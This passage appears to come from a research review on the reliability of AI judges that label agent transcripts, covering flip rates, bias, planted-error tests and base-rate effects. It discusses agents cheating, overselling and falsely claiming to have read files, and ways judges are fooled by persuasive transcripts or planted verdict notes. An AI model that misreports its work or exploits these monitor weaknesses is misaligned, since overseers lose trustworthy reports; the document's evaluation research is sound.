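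The human labels have problems too. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a scrolling tool with malformed arguments. Annotators placed the error on the tool call for two steps, then on the model output that produced the call for the next two. A judge that always chose the model output would match only half of these labels. Madvil and colleagues also found overlapping categories. "Goal deviation" covers a system that departs from its task, "instruction non-compliance" covers one that does something other than its task, and in one case annotators applied both to the same behaviour. A judge's low score may therefore partly reflect arbitrary choices by the annotators, and no judge could score perfectly against such labels.

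For row-level queries, these results support asking which kinds of error a run contains before asking where the errors are. They also matter for tools such as Docent that attach citations to a label, because a judge may correctly report a formatting error but cite the wrong step. A reviewer who checks only that step could then wrongly dismiss the label.

### Why these scores don't carry over to rare behaviours

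About half the runs in MobileJudgeBench succeeded, as did 44% of Ma and colleagues' validation sample. Ning and colleagues' kappa of 0.94 at 97% agreement implies that their sample was also evenly split. Cheating and severe overselling can be far rarer, so a judge that does well on a balanced set may be almost useless for detecting them.

The most accurate judge in MobileJudgeBench, the baseline with Gemini 3 Flash, has a recall of 96.3%, and its balanced accuracy implies a specificity of 84.7%. If a judge that detects cheating had the same error rates and agents cheated in 2% of runs, it would flag 16.9% of all runs, and only 11% of those flags would be correct. The 90.9% accuracy on the balanced set doesn't show this, because when half the runs are positive, a false-positive rate of 15% lowers accuracy by only about 7 points.

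Ma and colleagues' paper contains a real example. In their benchmark, a language model plays the user, and a separate judge checks whether this simulated user behaved sensibly. A human annotator found that it had failed in 10 of 100 transcripts:

| | Judge says it failed | Judge says it behaved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, according to the annotator | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Behaved, according to the annotator | 17 | 73 | 90 |
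| Total | 21 | 79 | 100 |

The judge and the annotator agreed on 77 of the 100 transcripts, whereas a judge that never reported a failure would have agreed with the annotator on 90. Kappa was 0.142. The judge found 4 of the 10 failures, and 17 of its 21 reports were false. It put the failure rate at 21%, more than twice the annotator's 10%.

Ma and colleagues use this judge to check whether bad simulated users distort their results. They remove every run in which it reports a failure and find that the ranking of the agents stays the same. If the judge makes the same errors across the benchmark, most of the runs they removed had no real failure and most of the runs with real failures stayed in, so the check provides little reassurance. The problem may still be small, since the annotator found few failures, but only the human labels support that conclusion.

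A random sample contains few cases of a rare behaviour such as cheating, so researchers may instead choose transcripts that look suspicious, for example because a keyword search or another judge flagged them. The cheating they find this way is likely to be conspicuous, so the judge's recall will look too high. The honest runs in such a sample also look more suspicious than ordinary honest runs, so the judge's specificity will probably look too low. Researchers can correct for these biases only if they know each transcript's chance of selection, as design-based supervised learning requires.

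## Repeat-run studies: whether judges agree with themselves and each other

A validation study measures recall and specificity from one set of the judge's labels. If the judge reads the same transcripts again with the same rubric, some of those labels will usually change.

### Why the same prompt can give different labels

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but with hosted models it often doesn't.

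Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the problem to server load. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A provider processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other customers' requests can therefore slightly change the probabilities the model calculates. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

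The lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a test with a smaller model, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running models, adopted the method. Analysts who run a judge on their own hardware can use it, but customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to implement it.

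Most such differences don't change a judge's label, just as both birthplaces above are correct. But a judge usually writes its reasoning before its label, so an early change in wording can occasionally lead to a different label.

Labels can also change when a provider updates its model. If an analyst requests a judge by a general name, the provider may switch that name to a new version while the analyst's code stays the same. Requesting a fixed version prevents this until the provider retires that version. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform retired the older one during the study.

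### Estimating the flip rate

The flip rate is the share of rows whose label changes when the same judge runs again. If a judge flags a transcript with probability q, two runs disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q). That probability is 0% when the judge always gives the same label and 50% when it flags the transcript half the time.

Two runs are enough for an estimate, because the analyst can simply count the rows with different labels. With more runs, the estimate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If a of R runs flag a row, that share is

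a(R − a) / [R(R − 1)/2]

Suppose a judge labels 200 transcripts three times, with the same result every time on 185 of them and a two-to-one split on the other 15. Two of the three pairs of runs disagree on each split transcript, so the flip rate is 15 × (2/3) / 200 = 5%. The share of transcripts whose label changed at all is 7.5%, but that share grows with the number of runs, so it isn't comparable between studies that used different numbers of runs.

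Extra rows improve the estimate more than extra runs do. With a flip rate of 5% and the pattern of flips that Ayyagari measured, two runs on 1,000 rows give a margin of about ±1.4 points. Ten runs on 200 rows also take 2,000 calls but give a margin of ±2 points.

A low flip rate can still be a problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the earlier judge, which flags 474 of 10,000 transcripts, has a flip rate of 2%, so about 200 labels change between two runs of the judge. If 100 transcripts lose their flag and 100 gain one, 21% of those flagged the first time are not flagged the second time. An analyst who opens the flagged transcripts would read a noticeably different set. The cheating rate would hardly change, because the gains and losses cancel. If labels flip independently, the number of flags has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 / 2) = 10, or 0.1 percentage points of the cheating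 rate.

### How often judges change their labels

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each on SummaC, a benchmark in which the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle more than two runs. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.33, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.63 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.79. Scores were lower when the judges had to pick the better of two chatbot conversations, and even Qwen gave the same answer all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

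Ayyagari tested newer models at temperature 0. Each judge compared answers from ten chatbots with a fixed reference answer and made every comparison ten times. The comparisons came from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (5,000 comparisons) and AlpacaEval 2 (8,050).

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
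| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

One judge was nearly deterministic, while another from the same company, on the same cloud platform, was about 40 times less stable. Gemini's flips on Arena-Hard were concentrated in 12.5% of comparisons, where about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed. It gave the same verdict all ten times on the other 87.5%.

These flips rarely affected the overall results. Across each judge's ten runs, no chatbot switched between beating the reference and losing to it. Rankings of closely matched chatbots were less stable. Gemini changed its ranking of two Llama models in four of the ten runs, and Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

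*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a much higher average of 13.6% for two small OpenAI models over 50 trials, but the figures aren't comparable. Yagubyan counts the share of trials that differ from the most common verdict. If a judge gives the same verdict 80% of the time, that share is 20%, while two runs disagree 32% of the time. The test covered only 29 questions, with pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality. It also used a temperature of 1 and shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so the order, rather than chance, may have caused some flips.

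Lowering the temperature makes judges more consistent, though not equally for every model. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three judges each scored 15 cases from the Thai bar exam three times at temperature 0. Claude 4.6 Opus was almost perfectly consistent, with an alpha of 0.998, compared with 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that switching off sampling lowers accuracy, but their evidence is weak because the drops, 0.2 to 0.7 points, were no larger than the variation between ordinary runs.

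For agents, the best evidence comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on reviewing sets of files and checked whether their final reports were honest about how many they had read. In 774 runs, the agent left some files unopened. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of these runs eight times, choosing one of three labels: the agent admitted the gap, did not mention it, or falsely claimed to have read everything.

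All eight labels matched in 91.1% of runs, and a single label matched the run's most common label 97.7% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of roughly 3–4%. Of the 69 runs with mixed labels, 43 were split between omitting the gap and making a false claim. Smyth and colleagues count both as misleading, so those splits don't affect their main result. Resampling the labels put the share of misleading reports between 80.5% and 81.7%, close to the published 80.4%.

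However, this judge never read a transcript. A program worked out which files the agent had opened, and the judge compared that list with the agent's report. A judge that has to find the evidence among hundreds of tool calls may well flip more often. (For phone transcripts, Wang and colleagues checked that their findings about which accuracy measures matter survive API nondeterminism.)

### Six judges on the same 128 transcripts

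Different judges usually agree with each other less than one judge agrees with itself. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that operate a simulated iPhone. The benchmark has 133 tasks in 26 apps, which all hold one fictional user's data. GPT-5.4 Mini uses each run's screenshots, actions and final answer to decide whether the agent succeeded and which of about eight criteria it met.

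To validate this judge, four people divided up 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and labelled them. Jang and colleagues then had five other models judge the same runs.

| Judge | Kappa with people | Share of runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20.3% |

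GPT-5.4 Mini passed 50 runs, with 6 false passes and 8 false failures, so people must have passed 52, or 40.6%. (The paper also gives a human pass rate of 35.2%, which doesn't fit these counts.) By these counts, all six judges were stricter than people, but GPT-5.4 was far stricter than the rest. It failed 27 of the 52 runs that people passed, and passed only one that people failed. Replacing GPT-5.4 Mini with the larger GPT-5.4 would have roughly halved the agent's measured success rate.

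GPT-5.4 was also the strictest of the four judges in Ma and colleagues' validation, where it marked 41% of successes as failures, so its strictness is probably not specific to one benchmark. The order of the other five judges is less certain, because a kappa from 128 transcripts has a margin of error of about ±0.1.

How well the judge agrees with people may also depend on which agent it is judging. GPT-5.4 Mini judged 32 runs from each of two other agents, and its kappa with people was 0.49 on runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 on runs by GPT-5.4 Mini itself, though these samples are small.

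Jang and colleagues also tried judging each step separately. The judge saw one screenshot with the agent's action and reasoning, and a criterion counted as met if the judge accepted it at any step. Agreement with people, measured by kappa, fell from 0.77 to 0.61 on task success and from 0.69 to 0.51 on individual criteria. The number of criteria wrongly marked as met rose from 79 to 188.

The "any step" rule explains much of this, because every step is another chance for a false positive. If the judge wrongly accepts an unmet criterion on 1% of steps, and its errors are independent, it will accept that criterion at least once in 29% of 34-step runs. Deepchecks' span-by-span system located errors well, but that doesn't mean judging steps separately is a good way to decide whether a whole task succeeded.

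### What majority voting can fix

An obvious remedy for unstable labels is to run the judge three times and keep the most common label. If each run is right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right when all three runs are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.939

If errors were independent, a majority vote of three runs would raise accuracy from 85% to about 94%. But runs of the same judge on the same transcript share many of their errors, and if every error repeated, voting would not improve accuracy at all. Suppose the judge gets 10% of transcripts wrong every time, perhaps because the rubric is unclear about them, and is right 94.4% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 85%, but voting raises it only to 89%.

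Haldar and Hockenmaier report balanced accuracy on SummaC for one run and for a majority vote of three runs, which shows how large the effect is in practice. The last column gives the result of applying the formula above to the single-run figure.

| Judge | One run | Majority of three | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 78.1% |
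| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 89.0% |

Qwen was the most consistent judge and gained the least, because most of its errors were the same in every run.

An analyst can use the flip rate to estimate how much voting could improve accuracy, without human labels. If a judge is right about a row with probability p, a majority vote over three runs raises its accuracy on that row by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is never more than half the row's flip rate. A judge with a 5% flip rate can therefore gain at most 2.5 percentage points. Voting lowers accuracy on rows where p is below one half.

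Yagubyan recommends more votes because it took 11 on average to reproduce the majority verdict of 50 trials with 95% probability. But that majority is the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong.

Majority voting over three labels needn't triple the number of calls. If the first two labels agree, a third can't change the result, so with a flip rate of 5% the average is 2.05 calls per row. The rows where the first two disagree are also good ones for a person to read.

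Votes from different models should share fewer errors than votes from one model, but they still share some. In iOSWorld, the five judges other than GPT-5.4 agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.90 (apparently kappa) but with people at only 0.67 to 0.79. This gap suggests the judges often made the same errors, though some of it may come from annotators' mistakes.

### Consistent labels can be consistently wrong

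A flip rate of 10% implies an average error rate of at least 5%, just as 10% disagreement between two annotators does. But a low flip rate doesn't imply a low error rate, since a judge that never flags anything has a flip rate of 0 and misses every cheat.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of answers the same score in all three runs at temperature 0, but agreement between two different judges was only moderate (alpha = 0.627). When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, even if each is consistent across runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the same problem in essay scoring. Most of its judges needed only one reading to produce a reliable score, but even the best judge's error was smaller than the typical gap between two trained human raters on only one of four essay sets. The paper concludes that repeated readings make a biased estimate more precise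 without removing the bias.

Repeated labels are evidence of consistency only if the judge produced each one afresh. *ZenBrain* (2026), a paper on memory for AI systems, discloses that a script copied two of its three retrieval repetitions from the first. Their agreement to four decimal places therefore verified nothing. Result caching also returns copies, so an analyst has to switch it off before measuring a flip rate.

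Providers may also cache answers without the analyst knowing. Ayyagari did nothing to prevent this, and so treats the measured flip rates as lower bounds. Adding a random string to each prompt would force a new answer, but the string itself might cause a few flips.

### What to check when the judge model changes

Ayyagari had two versions of Claude Sonnet score the same chatbot answers. Version 4.5 gave an average of 8.33 out of 10, and version 4.6 gave 7.64. An analyst who counts every score below 8 as a failure would probably report more failures for the same answers after updating the judge. The two versions also ranked about 5 of 45 pairs of chatbots in opposite orders on Arena-Hard.

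The human labels describe the transcripts, so they remain valid when the judge model changes. The analyst can run the new model on the same validation set, which costs about $330 for 500 transcripts with Astra, and measure recall and specificity again for each agent. The analyst also needs to recheck any score threshold, the flip rate and the share of unusable answers. A cascade needs new thresholds if either of its models changes.

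Comparisons over time should use the same judge throughout. If the model changed between March and April, the analyst should run the new version on March's transcripts too, or correct each month's rate using the error rates of the version that produced it. Otherwise, a change in the measured cheating rate could be due entirely to the new judge.

To catch unannounced model updates, an analyst can set aside 200 transcripts and judge them again every week, which costs $131 each time with Astra. With a known flip rate of 5%, about 10 labels should differ between any two weeks, and more than 16 should rarely differ. If 30 differ, or if nearly all the changes go in the same direction, the model has probably changed and the analyst should repeat the validation.

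## Controlled experiments on judge bias

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing and check whether the judge's label responds as it should. The label should stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as extra blank lines, but the judge should flag a planted error, such as a false claim in the agent's last message. Running the judge again on the same input shows how often its labels change without any edit.

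These experiments need few human labels, because the researchers know what they changed. The experiments can also show what causes a judge's labels to differ. Two agents' runs differ in many ways, but if two copies of one run differ only in length, any difference in their labels must come from length or chance. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) automated such tests for 12 types of bias. The method's main weakness is that planted errors may not resemble the ones agents make.

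### Planted errors in agent transcripts

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, defines nine ways to damage a correct transcript:

- change the value of an argument in a tool call
- remove a required argument
- add a meaningless argument
- replace a tool's name with that of another tool
- insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist
- alter a tool's output
- delete an intermediate step
- cut the run off halfway
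- add repeated steps that achieve nothing

The judge compares the damaged copy with the original and should prefer the original. Its choices show how often it notices wrong arguments and invented tool calls, and how often it prefers a padded run. However, KC reports results only for pairs of short texts, not for these agent tests.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports results for similar errors, with the judge labeling one run at a time, as in a row-level query. The runs come from a simulated customer-support desk, where a scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or escalates the case, and replies. A program changes one step of a correct run, then replays the run so that the tool outputs fit the change. This produced 300 faulty runs, which Mohammadi mixed with 100 clean ones.

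Because most faulty runs have a clean original in the set, Mohammadi can calculate

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

This is Youden's index for matched runs. It shows when a high recall is meaningless. One judge, Qwen2.5 14B, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have detected them. Its recall on those types was still between 34% and 76%, and it flagged the clean originals just as often. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, read every step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99% but it could not tell faulty runs from clean ones.

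When the 14B judge read every step, its results depended on the instruction. The table shows paired discrimination in percentage points.

| Planted fault | Told to check each step | Told to judge the final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without the eligibility check, or of the wrong amount | 100 | 100 |
| Policy request for an invented product code | 100 | 64 |
| Order looked up again instead of the policy | 100 | 12 |
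| Invented promise in the reply | 18 | 26 |

A judge can miss a wrong argument in a tool call, even with the evidence in its input, if the prompt directs its attention elsewhere. Mohammadi didn't test calls to nonexistent tools.

The judge that checked each step flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs had faults, perhaps only 55% of its flags would be correct.

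Real faults were also harder to detect than planted ones. When Qwen2.5 14B itself acted as the agent, Mohammadi's rule-based checks found faults in 13 of its 60 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The judge flagged 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had planted. In the seven it missed, the agent ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, which never happened with the planted faults. This fits the observation in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) that judges may do better on explicit signs of cheating than on subtle ones.

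### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

An analyst can also plant errors in their own transcripts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program for this from RAND, a US research nonprofit. The program reads log files from Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation framework. One model plans a series of edits that would make a run violate the rubric, a second rewrites the agent's messages one at a time, and a third tracks the changes so that later edits fit earlier ones. The program can also edit a run to satisfy the rubric. A person then accepts, corrects or rejects each result.

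Dev and colleagues tried this on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, with 16 edited transcripts of each kind.

| Judge | Planted violations missed | Corrected runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Opus seems to miss more violations than the others, but 16 transcripts are too few to confirm it. The 95% interval for its miss rate is 11% to 59%, which overlaps the 2% to 38% interval for 2 misses out of 16. Human review was essential, because people had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations. GPT-4o had produced the edits, and its safety training often interfered. It may also have had an advantage in judging edits it had made itself.

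The harness also tests changes that should make no difference, such as new spacing, a paraphrase, or a longer or shorter version of the same answer. Dev and colleagues conclude from three other benchmarks that layout affects judges more than wording does, but their data support this only weakly. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, judges gave the expected score to 35–53% of reformatted essays and 60% of paraphrased ones. However, they gave it to only 38% of identical copies, which is within the range for reformatted ones. On one of the two safety benchmarks, paraphrasing hurt judges' performance more than reformatting did. Each test had only about ten items, so much of the difference between results could be chance.

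Running the harness on one's own judge is more useful than choosing a judge from these results. Eight tests on ten transcripts take 80 calls, which would cost about $52 with Astra at the 60,000-token length used earlier. Eighty calls are enough to reveal a gross failure, such as a judge that misses half the planted errors, but too few to measure recall precisely.

### Trust in the agent's account

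The invented promises in Mohammadi's test resemble overselling. In one run, the agent's reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the transcript mentioned a subscription. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%.

Mohammadi used four such sentences. The judge that checked each step flagged one of them, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. In 39 of its 41 misses, the judge discussed the reply in its explanation, and in 11 it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. The overselling rubric's claim-by-claim procedure might prevent such misses, but Mohammadi did not test a separate check of the reply.

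Text inside a transcript can sway a judge. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), judged success rates were about 20 points above the true rates for an agent that presented its reasoning persuasively.

### Trust in earlier verdicts

Analysts may influence a judge by including an earlier verdict in its prompt, such as a reviewer's comment or a flag from a cheaper model. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Grounded but Not Immune*, using judges that could run code and inspect files as well as read the transcript. They had each judge label a run three times and took the majority answer. They then added a note claiming that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict, and took the majority of three more labels.

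With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. Voting removes much of the chance variation but not all, so a few of these reversals might have happened without the note. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

Telling the judge that an error was present shifted its labels far more than asking it to check for one, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". Notes that cited a domain expert had the most effect and those that cited another language model had the least, but even the latter shifted the labels substantially. On four of the five datasets, false notes that a run had failed did more damage than false notes that it had succeeded. In a chain of judges, telling the second judge that the first one flagged a run could therefore lead it to confirm false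 flags.

More investigation would not necessarily help. A panel of three models classified the cases in which a judge abandoned a correct verdict. In 67% of these cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, the judge had stated the right conclusion before changing it to match the note. A row-level judge without tools cannot check the environment, so there is little reason to expect it to resist such notes better.

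### Length and missed evidence

Two problems involve length: a judge may favour longer texts, and it may miss evidence in them.

KC tested whether judges prefer longer text by appending repeated sentences to short texts, which makes them longer and worse. Qwen2.5 7B preferred the padded version in 7.5% of comparisons in English, 17.5% in both Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each figure comes from only 40 comparisons of ten texts, so the difference between 3 and 10 wrong choices is weak evidence that the bias varies by language. This bias lowers BabelJudge's overall reliability score only when the judge prefers the padded version more than half the time, so none of these results lowered the score.

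A row-level judge labels each answer without a shorter version to compare it with. In Dev and colleagues' tests, these labels showed no clear preference for length. Lengthened answers received the expected label more often than unchanged copies on one of two safety benchmarks (77% against 68%) and less often on the other (65% against 83%).

Missed evidence is a more serious problem for agent transcripts. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) placed a key fact at the midpoint of agent runs and varied their length from 2 to 64 turns. Two of the seven models tested were almost perfect on short runs but barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-run results didn't predict this drop, and it wasn't visible in the average over all seven models, which declined smoothly in a way that no individual model did. Because the fact was always in the middle, the test can't show whether the models would have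 found it more easily at the beginning or end. The models also compared pairs of transcripts under a rule, so the result may not carry over exactly to single rows.

A validation set should contain long transcripts in the same proportion as the table, and the analyst should calculate recall for them separately. Recall could be 0.9 on 20-step runs but much lower on 200-step runs.

### Favouring the judge's own model family

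Claude may judge Claude's runs more favourably than a GPT model would, but a simple comparison of scores can't establish this bias. A judge may give its own model family high scores because that family is better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated judge bias from answer quality by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Four open-weight model families compared each other's answers in pairs. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, compared with 42.1% from the other three judges. Its own scores hid this advantage because Yi's answers were the weakest, and it gave them no more support than it gave the others. Qwen's judge favoured Qwen's answers by 7.6 points. Its own scores suggested 16 points because most judges liked Qwen's answers. Across the four families, the advantage judges gave their own family's answers ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

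Judges of single outputs have the same bias, though usually a milder one. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges yes/no questions with answers that a program could check. They looked only at outputs that failed, and calculated

ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own outputs / false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

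A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. When judges checked whether responses followed instructions such as "use no commas", most ratios were between 1.0 and 1.5, and only two were clearly above 1. When they judged whether code would pass a test, several had ratios close to 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were at 1.7 and 1.8, and GPT-5 was at 20. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, so its ratio is probably high because its error rate on other models' code was very low. For example, error rates of 0.5% on other models' code and 10% on its own would give a ratio of 20.

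Difficulty explains part of these figures. A strong model's mistakes may be hard for any judge to spot, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that researchers should compare them with mistakes by an equally capable model. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by difficulty, the ratio for GPT-oss-120B fell from 6.0 to between 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups. Difficulty alone doesn't explain GPT-5's ratio, which stayed around 14 in those groups.

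Even a modest bias can affect rankings. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored its own responses about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjustment for its general leniency.

Hiding the agent's name removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested medical answers. The text itself seems to matter more than the name. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability, on average, that they assigned tokens in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, although this result doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias.

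None of these experiments measured self-preference on agent transcripts. Tool outputs make up much of a transcript and don't come from any model, so the bias could be weaker there. Until someone tests this, comparing two agents is safer with a judge from a different model family than either agent, because self-preference would make the judge's error rates differ between the two.

Row-level judges normally avoid a related bias. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that a model judged an action more leniently when the action appeared in its own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Telling the model that it had written the action didn't have this effect alone. A judge that reads each transcript in a new call should therefore be stricter than an agent asked at the end of its run whether it cheated.

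### Order of answers and labels

When a judge compares two answers, its choice often depends on which comes first. Awuni and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, and the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. Random guessing would have changed the winner in about 50% of cases, so the judges must often have chosen by position. Gemma's rate was 78.8%. In KC's tests, Qwen2.5 7B was inconsistent in a third to half of cases.

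A judge that reads one transcript per call can't have this bias, which is another reason to follow Transluce's advice and assess transcripts separately. But Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges tend to prefer score options at particular positions in the rubric's list, and that the preferred position varies between models. When one prompt asks about several criteria, their order also affects the scores.

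An analyst can check for this by running the validation set twice, once with "match" listed before "no match" and once with the order reversed. If more labels change than the flip rate predicts, the order affects the labels. Using a few random orders was enough to reduce this error for most of the models Xu and colleagues tested, but it brought the scores closer to human ones mainly for the strongly biased models.

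### Estimating bias together with the main result

When analysts have human labels and judge labels for the same runs, they can use the UK AI Security Institute's framework to assess both which agent cheats more and whether the judge is biased with a single regression. The institute's *LLM judges on trial* (July 2025) introduces the framework, and *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives the details.

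For yes/no labels, a simple version is

log-odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × agent + β₃ × grader × agent

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Grader is +1 for the judge and −1 for people, and agent is +1 for A and −1 for B. β₁ shows whether the judge flags more runs than people do, β₂ shows whether A gets more flags than B, and β₃ shows whether the gap in flags between A and B differs between the judge and people.

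Suppose that people and a judge from A's model family label the same 200 runs by each agent, with these invented results:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by people | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Flagged by the judge | 16% | 14% | 15% |

The judge flags 15% of runs overall, the same as people do, so checking its overall rate would not reveal a problem. But it reduces the gap between the agents from 10 points to 2. The regression gives β₁ = 0.03, β₂ = 0.24 and β₃ = −0.16. β₁ is close to zero because the judge is neither stricter nor more lenient on average, and β₃ is negative because the judge is more lenient on A.

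β₃ is easier to interpret as a ratio of odds. According to people, A's odds of a flag are 2.25 times B's (0.25 against 0.11). According to the judge, they are 1.17 times B's. The second figure is 52% of the first, which equals e^(4β₃). If we treat the four rates as independent, the 95% interval for that 52% runs from 23% to 115%, so 200 runs per agent can't rule out chance. With 1,000 per agent, it would run from 36% to 74%. Taking into account that both graders labelled the same runs would usually narrow these intervals.

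The regression doesn't show why the judge is easier on A. The judge might favour models from its own family, or A's messages might be easier to follow. Dubois and colleagues' example therefore adds a second judge from B's family. If each judge is easier on the model from its own family, self-preference is the likely explanation. If both are easier on A, something about A's runs probably misleads them.

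The same approach works for length. If the judge's length coefficient differs from the human one, that is evidence of bias. A positive coefficient for the judge alone doesn't prove bias, since agents may really cheat more in long runs.

For scores from 1 to 10, Dubois and colleagues use an ordered version of the regression, which doesn't assume that the step from 5 to 6 means as much as the step from 9 to 10. They fit it with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each coefficient. The fitted model can also be used to simulate how well graders would agree if they were all equally strict. In one example, the graders' agreement was worse than chance but rose substantially after this adjustment, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness. A later version of the work, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presents the framework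 as a way to correct biases as well as detect them. These examples use simulated data to illustrate the method, so they don't show how large the biases are in practice.

### Which changes to the prompt help?

Brown and colleagues tested four ways to reduce the influence of a false note, using Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. One was a one-line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable. Another required the judge to cite specific evidence for every requirement. A third gave the judge rules that the researchers had derived from its past runs. The fourth added a second pass that overturned any "fail" verdict without a specific observed failure.

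In the test, the note always contradicted the judge's original answer, so it was right whenever the judge had been wrong, and some of the verdicts it changed became correct. The last column shows what this would mean for a hypothetical judge that is right 80% of the time without a note.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
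| None | 18% | 30% | 71.6% |
| Required citations | 16% | 19% | 71.0% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | 73.0% |
| Derived rules | 8% | 13% | 76.2% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% | 78.4% |

Requiring citations slightly reduced accuracy in this example, because it prevented more good corrections than bad ones. It probably did little to counter the note because the judge had usually found the right evidence already. The one-line warning worked best, although Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see. Leaving the note out would keep accuracy at 80%.

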